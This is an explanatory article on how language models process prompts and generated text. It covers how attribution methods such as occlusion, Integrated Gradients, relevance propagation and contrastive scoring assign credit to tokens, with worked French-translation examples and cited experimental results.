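# Which tokens matter while a language model reads its prompt and while it writes its answer

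## How a language model reads and writes, and how tokens are scored

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To generate text, software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Chat assistants produce their answers by repeating this step.

Attribution methods score each earlier piece of text by how much it contributed to one such prediction. A developer who finds an invented fact in a machine-written summary can use these scores to investigate whether it came from a passage in the source document or from the model's own previous sentence. Nguyen (2026) works through this case in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. To interpret the scores, one needs to know how the model processes the text it receives and the text it writes, and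 what the common scoring methods compute.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt is all the tokens the model receives before it starts writing. Besides the user's question, it usually contains system text from the operator and chat-template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins. Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the front. The tokens the model then generates are the output.

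We use an example from Nguyen throughout. The prompt is *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and the output is *Le chien est noir.* For simplicity, we count each word as one token, although a real tokeniser may split "chien" or "noir" into parts.

Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, … for the output tokens, and y<ₜ for all output tokens before yₜ. The probability of the whole output is then a product with one factor per token:

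p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y<ₜ)

For the example this gives

p(Le | x) · p(chien | x, Le) · p(est | x, Le chien) · p(noir | x, Le chien est) · p(. | x, Le chien est noir)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. Each factor is the probability of one step, in which the model predicts a token from all the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. Xiao and Zhu (2026) compute it this way in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*. The formula holds for any text y, including text that a person wrote and the model would never have produced.

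The factor for "noir" depends on both "black", which the user typed, and "Le chien est", which the model wrote. This dependence on both the prompt and the model's own output is the difficulty that recurs throughout the subject.

### Layers and causal attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each of these two parts adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, a final operation converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

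In attention, every position i has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The layer compares the query at position i with the keys at positions j, turns the results into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in those proportions:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),  oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,  with j ≤ i

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. A layer runs this computation several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each copy is called an attention head.

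The condition j ≤ i, called the causal mask, means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at "dog" can therefore contain information from "Translate to French" but not from "black", which comes later. Similarly, when a question follows a passage, the model processes the passage without access to the question.

That restriction can reduce accuracy when a model reads its prompt, where all tokens are available from the start. Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, fine-tuned seven models with the mask lifted inside each block of the prompt and compared them with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. Lifting the mask raised average accuracy on eight commonsense tests in all seven models, from 63.3 to 68.6 percent in the smallest and by roughly one to two points in the four largest. Standard models still keep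 the mask because it reduces the computation needed to write.

### The reading phase and the generation phase

Under the causal mask, a new token at the end of the text changes nothing at earlier positions. Software can therefore store the keys and values from those positions in a key-value cache and reuse them at every later step. The cache grows with each new token because it holds one key and one value per token for each head that stores them, in every attention layer.

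The model works with the cache in two phases. In the reading phase, called prefill, the network processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache. This pass predicts the next token at every position of the prompt, but ordinary chat software uses only the last prediction. That prediction is the distribution for y₁, so "Le" comes from the same pass that processes the prompt.

The generation phase, or decoding, starts when "Le" goes back into the network as a new position. Each layer computes a query, key and value for this token, adds the key and value to the cache, and uses the query to attend to everything stored there. The network then produces a probability distribution for the next token, "chien". The model repeats these steps until it produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. According to Xiao and Zhu, arithmetic limits the speed of the reading phase, while memory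 traffic limits the speed of generation because the model must read the cache again for each new token.

The two phases use the same weights and the same mask. Feeding the prompt and "Le chien est" through the network in a single pass gives "noir" the same probability as during generation, apart from rounding. Analysts can therefore compute attribution scores for an output after the model has finished writing it.

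In many recent models, most layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size state that each new token updates. Kimi K3 has 69 such layers out of 93 (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*), and Qwen3.5-4B has 24 out of 32 (*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, 2026). These layers blend earlier tokens into one running summary, so they have no separate entry for "black" to look up. The factorisation and the two phases are unchanged, but only about a quarter of the layers have softmax attention weights.

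### Scoring the tokens behind one prediction

An attribution method needs a number to explain. For the word "noir" a natural choice is

f = log p(noir | x, Le chien est)

and the method gives each earlier token a score for its contribution to f. Other choices of f, or of the tokens that may receive a score, answer different questions. Every method also rests on a comparison, because a contribution is a difference between the actual text and some text that lacks the token. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. The main families differ in what they take "lacking the token" to mean.

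**Occlusion**, or leave-one-out, takes it literally. Remove token i, run the model again, and record the change:

occlusionᵢ = f(text) − f(text without token i)

Suppose the model gives "noir" a probability of 0.90 after the full prompt and "Le chien est", and blanking out only "black" lowers that probability to 0.03. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) The occlusion score of "black" is ln 0.90 − ln 0.03 ≈ 3.4, so "black" made "noir" thirty times as probable. If blanking out "The" instead lowers the probability only to 0.88, the score of "The" is about 0.02. Every run includes "Le chien est", so the score measures the effect of "black" on this step but not any effect it had on the three words before.

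Occlusion is easy to understand and needs no access to the inside of the model, but it requires one additional run per token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says this takes too much computation for modern models. The text with a gap in it may also be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change can come from the gap being unusual. The ReAGent method, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses for comparison, fills the gap with plausible alternatives. If "white" replaces "black", the score measures what "black" contributes relative to "white". Occlusion can also underrate redundant tokens. If a prompt mentioned the colour twice, removing either mention would change little, so both would score near zero. Methods such as SHAP address this by removing tokens in many combinations, which takes much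 more computation.

**Gradient times input** avoids the repeated runs by scoring all tokens with one backward pass through the network. The pass computes the gradient of f with respect to each token's embedding. This gradient describes how f responds to a tiny change in the embedding. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adding up the products gives the token's score.

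But the effect of a tiny change can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero too, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the function from 1 to 0. Similarly, when a model is almost certain of "noir", small changes to "black" hardly affect the probability of "noir", even if removing "black" would sharply lower it.

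**Integrated Gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose as a remedy, collects gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The baseline stands for missing information. For text, it is often an embedding of all zeros. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real embeddings. A token's score is the sum of IGᵢ over the numbers in its embedding. Software approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

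On the function with the plateau, the path from 0 to 2 has gradient 1 on its first half and 0 on its second. The average is ½, and multiplied by the distance of 2 it gives a score of 1, exactly the change in the function. This is no accident. For suitably smooth functions the method satisfies an identity called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores add up to the difference in f between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. They depend on the baseline, and the points along the path are mixtures that don't correspond to real words. Completeness can also fail in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. The selection of sub-networks switches abruptly along the path, and the gradients don't capture these jumps. In OLMoE-1B-7B, Nguyen found that the scores left a median of 47 percent of the change in f unaccounted for, even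 with 200 points on the path. Freezing the selection reduced the gap to 17 percent.

**Relevance propagation** starts from the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total is the same in every layer. In a purely linear network, the result equals that of occlusion. But attention multiplies quantities together, and there is no obvious way to divide a product into shares.

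You and colleagues show the consequence with y = x₁x₂x₃, where the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and y is 24. A common rule splits relevance equally between two factors. If the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 6 to each of the others. If it computes the same function by starting with x₂x₃, x₁ receives the 12. The table also lists the scores from the other formulas, with zero as the stand-in for "absent".

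| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Relevance propagation, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance propagation, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Occlusion gives each factor the full 24, because the product is zero without it, so the scores add up to three times the output. Such disagreement is also common in real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

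**Attention weights** require the least extra computation to use as scores, because the model computes them anyway. But if a head at the last position puts a weight of 0.4 on "black", that number describes only one head in one layer, not the overall importance of "black". Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, points out that information from different tokens mixes more and more from layer to layer, so a head that puts a high weight on the position of "black" in a late layer may retrieve information that came from other tokens. Attention rollout follows this mixing by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers. You et al. object that it still ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Even a large weight contributes almost nothing if the value vector is close to zero.

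### Attention sinks

That last case is very common. In many models, a large part of all attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, define a sink as a token that draws a great deal of attention but carries little content.

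The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, even when no earlier token holds anything the head could use. The spare weight would then go to the first token because every later position can see it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80 percent of attention in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model went to the BOS token for a typical prompt. They also examined a head in another model, Gemma 7B, that becomes active after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. BOS had the smallest value vector of all the tokens, so the head adds almost nothing when it attends there.

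Sink tokens need to be present, but their content hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a long book and kept only the 1,024 most recent tokens in the cache. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones, it was 5.40. When they replaced the original first four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60.

A high attribution score on the first token needs careful interpretation under any method. Its attention weight mostly reflects idle heads. Its occlusion score could also be large because removing a sink can disturb attention throughout the network, so the score would reflect that disturbance as well as any information the token held. Integrated Gradients is also affected. Across 120 short questions, Nguyen found 36 percent of the total absolute score on chat-template tokens, much of it on BOS.

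The strength of the effect depends on the model. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a learned gate that lets a head output almost nothing, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes how OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use an extra learned term in the softmax to absorb surplus attention in place of the first token. However, Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect when they trained models of about one million parameters with and without one. It is therefore worth measuring the first token's share before interpreting a new model's scores.

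## What the scores of a single step explain

### The attribution table

Applied to one step, an attribution method returns one row of scores. The row for "noir" has a score for every prompt token and for "Le", "chien" and "est". Stacking the rows of all steps gives an attribution table, with one row per predicted token and one column per earlier token. Each row is one token longer than the row above it. Four rows from the translation example show the pattern:

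| Predicted token | Prompt tokens with a score | Output tokens with a score |
|---|---|---|
| black | Translate, to, French, The, dog, is | none |
| Le | the whole prompt | none |
| chien | the whole prompt | Le |
| noir | the whole prompt | Le, chien, est |

The table has three regions. The prompt-to-prompt region holds the scores of prompt tokens for predictions inside the prompt, such as the prediction of "black" after "The dog is". The prompt-to-output region holds the scores of prompt tokens for output tokens, and the output-to-output region holds the scores of output tokens for later output tokens.

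With P prompt tokens and T output tokens, the regions have P(P−1)/2, P·T and T(T−1)/2 cells. Without punctuation, the example has seven prompt words and four output words, so the regions have 21, 28 and 6 cells. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 1,000, they have 4,950, 100,000 and 499,500. About 83 percent of the cells in the answer's rows then belong to output tokens, regardless of how the model uses its prompt.

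The row for "black" explains how predictable the word was after "The dog is", while its column shows what the word contributed to later predictions, including "noir". A word to which the model gave almost no probability can still be essential for the answer.

Few methods fill the whole table. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that earlier methods for explaining outputs set the scores of output tokens to zero and add up the rest. Their own table keeps those scores but has no rows for the prompt, because they want to explain the output.

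### Reading and writing are the same computation

Suppose the model has written "Le chien est" and is about to predict "noir". If a developer had instead put those three words at the start of the model's reply and asked it to continue, the network would apply the same weights and causal mask to the same tokens, and nothing in its input would indicate who chose them. The probability of "noir" would therefore be the same, and an attribution method with the same settings would return the same row of scores.

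The two sequences must match exactly, including the template tokens. If a user types "Le chien est" as part of the question, the marker that ends the user's turn comes after it, so the sequence is different and the scores may differ.

On real hardware, rounding also makes the results differ slightly, because the sum of many rounded numbers depends on the order of addition. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generating text from a cache with recomputing the whole text at every step, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed in 600 examples per model. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two methods produced different text in every pair of runs, and the mean KL divergence between their predictions was above 10. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.) Rounding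 alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, since another 16-bit test in the same paper found a divergence of only about 0.11 for the same models.

Developers who train models on their own outputs need the probabilities computed during generation to agree with those computed during training. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities from a standard 16-bit generation engine with those from training software that rescored the same tokens. The log-probabilities differed by an average of 0.0008 per token, or less than a tenth of a percent in probability.

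Single tokens can differ much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports gaps of nearly 1 in log-probability for extreme tokens, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. For one sentence, the training software gave the highest probability to a different next token than the generation software did. The log-probabilities matched bit for bit when both programs used the same model code and a fixed order of operations, which confirms that the discrepancy comes from the software and not from a difference between reading and writing. When scoring a saved output, it is still worth checking that the recomputed log-probabilities match those from generation.

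In some designs, however, moving the boundary between prompt and output can change the scores even when the text stays the same. The models that Katz and colleagues fine-tuned let prompt tokens attend to later tokens in the same block. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a faster form of attention in which each position attends only to selected blocks of the prompt. The selection for a prompt position can depend on later prompt tokens, although the position never attends to them. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) adds computation that runs only during generation.

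One other difference between the phases in a standard model is who chose the tokens. Somebody else supplied the prompt, whereas the model picked each output token from its own predictions, so the output is usually text to which the model assigns high probability. The output also reflects the prompt. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averages of the model's internal vectors behave differently over prompt tokens than over generated tokens. The same computation can produce this difference because the two kinds of text differ.

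While the model reads the prompt, the software discards its predictions because the next token is already given. After "The dog is", the model might predict "friendly", but the prompt continues with "black". A row in the prompt-to-prompt region therefore explains the probability of a prompt token, which the model may have considered unlikely, whereas the rows for the output explain tokens that the model chose.

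The steps also differ in their distance from the prompt. "Le" comes right after it, while the 500th output token comes after 499 tokens of the model's own text. Those nearby tokens determine much of the grammar, so the row of scores for a late step can look very different from the row for an early one.

### The Attribution Contract

Even for a single step, the scores depend on which tokens are eligible to receive them and what stays fixed. Nguyen proposes stating these choices explicitly and calls the statement an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

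- Score: the number to explain, such as the log-probability of a token.
- Conditioning: what stays fixed during the calculation.
- Output: the token or passage to explain.
- Process: how the model generates text, here from left to right.
- Eligible features: the tokens that may receive a score.

A fixed token stays in the input with its real value and still affects the prediction, but the method doesn't blank it out or score it.

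For autoregressive models, Nguyen describes three contracts. This is how they apply to the example:

| | Local next-token | Prompt-conditioned | Span-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" after the prompt and "Le chien est" | the same | log-probability of "Le chien est noir" after the prompt |
| Fixed | nothing | Le chien est | Le chien est noir |
| Output | noir | noir | Le chien est noir |
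| Process | left to right | left to right | left to right, summed over the steps |
| Eligible | prompt, Le, chien, est | prompt | prompt |

Under the local next-token contract, the scores show which of all the earlier tokens helped predict "noir". The word "est" makes an adjective likely, "Le chien" requires a masculine form, and "black" supplies the colour. In Nguyen's illustration, most of the score goes to "Le chien est".

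Under the prompt-conditioned contract, the scores show which prompt tokens explain "noir", given that the model has already written "Le chien est". In the illustration, most of the score is now on "black". The model, its prediction and the attribution method are unchanged.

A span-level score covers the whole phrase, including the steps that produced "Le" and "chien", so "French" and "dog" should matter more than they do for "noir" alone. Adding scores over several steps also creates new problems. Because the output stays fixed, the result explains why this text was probable but doesn't show what the model would have written after a different prompt.

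Which passages to consider as possible influences depends on the task. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) say a passage influenced an output if removing it makes that output substantially less probable. They consider the sentences of a supplied document when they want citations for an answer, and the model's own written reasoning when they want to find out how it reached a conclusion.

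### How much of the score falls on the output

Nguyen tested how much these choices matter in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model. The model answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, always taking the most probable next token and writing at most 16 tokens per answer. For each output token, Nguyen used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of all-zero embeddings to explain the token's logit, the raw number the network assigns to it before softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

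Under the local next-token contract, the average shares of the absolute score were as follows. The right-hand column recalculates them without the template tokens.

| Tokens | Share | Share without template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own output | 29% | 45% |
| Question | 25% | 39% |
| System prompt | 10% | 16% |
| Chat-template tokens | 36% | – |

The prompt, including the template, received 71 percent of the total absolute score. But much of the template's share went to the BOS token, an attention sink. Without the template tokens, the model's own output has the largest share of the three remaining groups, though the two prompt groups together still have more than half. Because the shares use absolute scores, a token that lowered the logit adds to its group's share just as one that raised it does.

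Nguyen then held the output fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On average, about 2.8 of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

It may seem odd that the order of the prompt tokens should depend on whether the output tokens are eligible. A small function shows how this happens. Let a and b stand for two prompt tokens and o for an output token, and let

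f = 3·a·o + 2·b

Tokens a, b and o are all 1 in the actual text and 0 in the baseline. Token a matters only in combination with o, while b acts alone. If all three are eligible, Integrated Gradients moves them from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for a is 3·o, which averages 1.5 as o goes from 0 to 1, so a scores 1.5. Token o also scores 1.5, and b scores 2. If o instead stays fixed at 1, the gradient for a is 3 throughout, so a scores 3 and ranks above b, which still scores 2.

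Occlusion would not show this effect. It blanks out one token at a time, so a scores 3 and b scores 2 whether or not o is eligible. Only their shares of the total would change. The correlation of 0.63 therefore applies to Integrated Gradients in this model and may not hold for other methods.

The shares have a similarly narrow basis. They come from one method and one main language model. That model's switching between experts causes problems for Integrated Gradients, although the rankings usually beat random ones in removal tests. The answers were also very short, so an output token had at most 15 output tokens before it, and the first had none. The experiment shows that these choices can change the result considerably, but 29 percent is not a general estimate of how much models draw on their own output.

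### From "most of the score" to "the prompt did not matter"

With longer answers, output tokens may well hold most of the score. It is then tempting to reason as follows:

1. The scores measure how much each earlier token contributed to this prediction.
2. The model's own output tokens hold most of the total score.
3. So the prompt contributed little to this prediction.
4. So the prompt did not matter for the answer.

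The opening premise is acceptable if "contributed" means contributed according to the chosen method and baseline. Whether output tokens hold most of the score has to be measured. In Nguyen's experiment they did not, even without the template tokens. Where they do, it may be partly because there are so many of them, as in the example where they fill 83 percent of the answer's cells.

The prompt can contribute a lot even when the output has most of the score. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the model gives "noir" a probability of 0.90. Blanking out "black" in the prompt lowers it to 0.03. In the output, blanking out "est" lowers it to 0.009, since the model would then predict a verb, and blanking out "Le chien" as a unit lowers it to 0.30. The occlusion scores are 3.4 for "black", 4.6 for "est" and 1.1 for "Le chien". If all other words score close to zero, the output has 63 percent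 of the total, even though "noir" would be thirty times less likely without "black".

The conclusion about the whole answer fails for a different reason. The row for "noir" takes "Le chien est" as given, but the model wrote those words because of the prompt. "French" might score close to zero in this row because "Le chien est" already establishes the language, even though "French" is the reason those words are in French. Part of this indirect influence appears instead in the row for "Le", where the prompt must receive the entire score because there are no output tokens yet.

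Treating scores on the model's own output as evidence about the prompt is a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a developer might score an invented fact in a summary under the local next-token contract, find most of the score on the preceding words of the summary, and conclude that the source document had nothing to do with the error. The scores don't support this conclusion, because they only show which tokens helped to predict the next one.

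Nguyen recommends a different contract for this case. Only the document's tokens are eligible, the summary up to the invented passage stays fixed, and the score is the log-probability of the whole passage. Some token will always rank first, even if the document hardly mattered, so it helps to measure the total effect as well, for example by blanking out the whole document and checking how much the passage's log-probability falls. Both measurements leave out any influence the document had through the earlier words of the summary.

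### Why this token and not another

The number to explain also affects the ranking. Nguyen compared three choices for the same output token: its logit, its log-probability and its probability.

| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

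The gradients explain why. Write zₖ for the logit of token k and pₖ for its probability. Then

∇ log pₖ = ∇zₖ − Σᵥ pᵥ ∇zᵥ

∇pₖ = pₖ · ∇ log pₖ

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The log-probability compares the logit of token k with a weighted average of all logits. If a prompt token raises every logit by the same amount, it receives credit for the logit of "noir" but none for its log-probability. The gradient of the probability is the same as that of the log-probability except for the factor pₖ. At a single point, this factor doesn't affect the ranking. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the factor gives more weight to the points where "noir" is already probable.

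Nguyen defines the contracts with log-probabilities, but the shares in the experiment come from logits. The two rankings correlate at only 0.57, so the shares might also differ if they were computed from log-probabilities.

Other comparisons are possible. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, subtract the plain average of all logits. Contrastive attribution compares the token with one specific alternative. To explain why the model wrote token a and not token b, it uses

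f = zₐ − z_b = log pₐ − log p_b

The two forms are equal because the softmax denominator cancels out. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) expresses a token's contrastive score as its contribution to the logit of a minus its contribution to the logit of b. This holds for occlusion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, because all three are linear in f.

The French example shows what the subtraction does. The table adds invented numbers for "blanc" (white) and "noire", the feminine form of "noir". The last three columns give occlusion scores.

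| Blanked out | p(noir) | p(blanc) | p(noire) | noir | noir, not blanc | noir, not noire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| black | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 3.4 | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| Le chien | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| est | 0.009 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The word "est" has the highest ordinary score, but it makes all three adjectives more probable by the same factor, so its contrastive scores are zero. "Black" explains why the model wrote "noir" and not "blanc", and "Le chien" explains why it chose the masculine form. The ordinary score for "noir" combines these reasons.

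*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapts three attribution methods to language models in this way. In its main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input gives the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. In the contrastive scores, "dog" counts towards "barking" over "crying", and "stop" counts towards "barking" over "walking".

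Another test used pairs of sentences in which the deciding word is known. For example, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". In GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. This suggests that contrastive scores are especially useful late in an output, where nearby words can otherwise hide the prompt's contribution.

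The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without scores, 64.0 percent with gradient times input and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version. With occlusion they were right 63.1 percent of the time, and with its contrastive version 64.6 percent.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to mistakes on standard benchmarks, using a form of relevance propagation. They looked for the first token where an answer went wrong and an alternative that would have led to a correct one. Because of attention sinks, they excluded BOS and other special tokens when normalising the scores.

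A user asked for a travel plan without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then ranked a comma above "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B, but in the small model it did not. Across such failures of the small model, larger models gave more negative scores to both the instructions and the answer written so far. The method can separate the prompt's influence from the output's here because tokens in both can be scored and the question is specific.

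Contrastive scores are limited mainly because many mistakes can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens. Tan and colleagues found a suitable pair in only about 200 of 926 failures across four benchmarks. The share ranged from 17 percent on long agent tasks to 41 percent on mathematics, and many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even with a pair. Contrastive scores also keep the earlier output fixed, so they can't show how the prompt led the model to the point where it chose between the two tokens.

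## Which tokens matter while the prompt is read

A prompt token can matter because it helps the model predict the rest of the prompt, although chat software discards those predictions. It can also matter because it affects the stored keys and values that the model later uses to write its answer.

The translation prompt shows how much these can differ. The table gives occlusion scores, based on invented probabilities, for the next word of the prompt and for "Le", the first word of the output.

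| Blanked out | Next prompt word | Score | "Le" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | "French": 0.15 → 0.005 | 3.4 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.02 |
| French | "The": 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 4.5 |

After "Translate to", the name of a language is likely, so "to" makes "French" thirty times as probable. But the model would probably still translate into French without "to", so "to" hardly affects the probability of "Le" in the answer. "French" barely helps the model predict the English sentence that follows, but it determines the language of the answer.

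A prompt token can also affect the output through the cache entries of later prompt tokens. For example, the keys and values for "dog" may already reflect the instruction to translate into French.

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, but it can still learn to store information for later, because errors at later tokens also adjust how it computes earlier keys and values. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares two explanations of how this works. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something at a position that doesn't help predict the next token but will help further on. Under "breadcrumbs", the same computation that helps predict the next token also happens to be useful later. A transformer learned pre-caching on an artificial task. On natural language, breadcrumbs explained the results better, especially in small models, but pre-caching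 became more important in larger ones. In large models, how much a token helps predict the prompt may therefore be a poorer guide to how much it helps with the answer.

### How much context a prediction needs

One way to find the tokens that help predict a text is to give the model more and more of the preceding context. Cífka and Liutkus (2022) do this in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*. The method has three steps:

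1. Predict a token from only the last token before it, then from the last two, and so on up to 1,023.
2. Compare each prediction with the one from all 1,023 tokens. Write D(c) for the KL divergence between the full-context prediction and the prediction from the last c tokens.
3. Score the token c places back by how much the divergence falls when that token joins the context:

score(c) = D(c − 1) − D(c)

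D(1,023) is zero, so the scores from the second-nearest token to the farthest add up to D(1), the total change in the prediction due to the text beyond the nearest token. In an example from a Harry Potter novel, the model has to predict "birds" after "mortally afraid of". The divergence falls sharply when the context grows to include "owl" and "swoop" from a few sentences earlier.

A high score means that a token adds something the text after it doesn't contain. If a prompt mentions a name twice, the later mention gets most of the credit, whereas both mentions could score near zero under occlusion.

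The method needs only the model's output probabilities. It takes about one run per token of the document, because each run predicts every token in a stretch of text from the tokens before it in that stretch. Moving the start forward one token at a time produces all the context lengths. The model must handle text that begins mid-document, which GPT-2 and similar models learned to do from training data cut at arbitrary points. A chat model may react differently when the opening template tokens are missing.

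Cífka and Liutkus tested two versions of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on eight English documents with 20,672 tokens. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. GPT-J's error levelled off at around 16 to 64 tokens for most parts of speech, but not for proper nouns. These were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but they became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens and kept getting easier with longer contexts. Average scores fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance.

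Newer, larger models also favor nearby text. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B on six kinds of documents, including government reports and book chapters. For each sampled position, they looked for the shortest stretch of preceding text from which the model ranked the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of the second-ranked token. In texts of up to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80 percent of predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

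That figure covers only tokens that the models predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so it leaves out many of the hardest cases. Vakilian and colleagues also measured how much context was needed to keep the whole probability distribution close to the full-context one, rather than only preserve the top choice. Under a loose threshold, short contexts still usually sufficed, though less often. Under a strict threshold, the required lengths were spread much more evenly, and many predictions in the shorter texts needed either very little context or nearly all of it. Distant text thus affects the probabilities more often than it changes the most likely word.

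An instruction at the top of a long prompt can determine the answer, but it will usually score low on such measures because it rarely helps predict words thousands of tokens later.

### Which words raise the probability of the next one

Context length probing adds tokens in a fixed order. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, instead split the network's internal vectors into one share per input token and follow the shares from layer to layer:

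1. At the start, the vector at each position belongs entirely to the token there.
2. Attention adds up value vectors in certain proportions. With the proportions from the actual run, the same sum works for each token's share separately.
3. Layer normalisation rescales the vector. The method scales every share with the standard deviation of the whole vector.
4. The feed-forward network applies a curved function. The method replaces the curve with its tangent at the actual input, multiplies each share by the slope and puts the constant part into a remainder that belongs to no token.
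5. The final operation turns the shares into contributions to the logits.

Write z for the vector of logits, zₖ for the contribution of token k and b for the remainder. Then

z = Σₖ zₖ + b

and the score of token k for the next word w is

ΔLPₖ = log₂ softmax(z)_w − log₂ softmax(z − zₖ)_w

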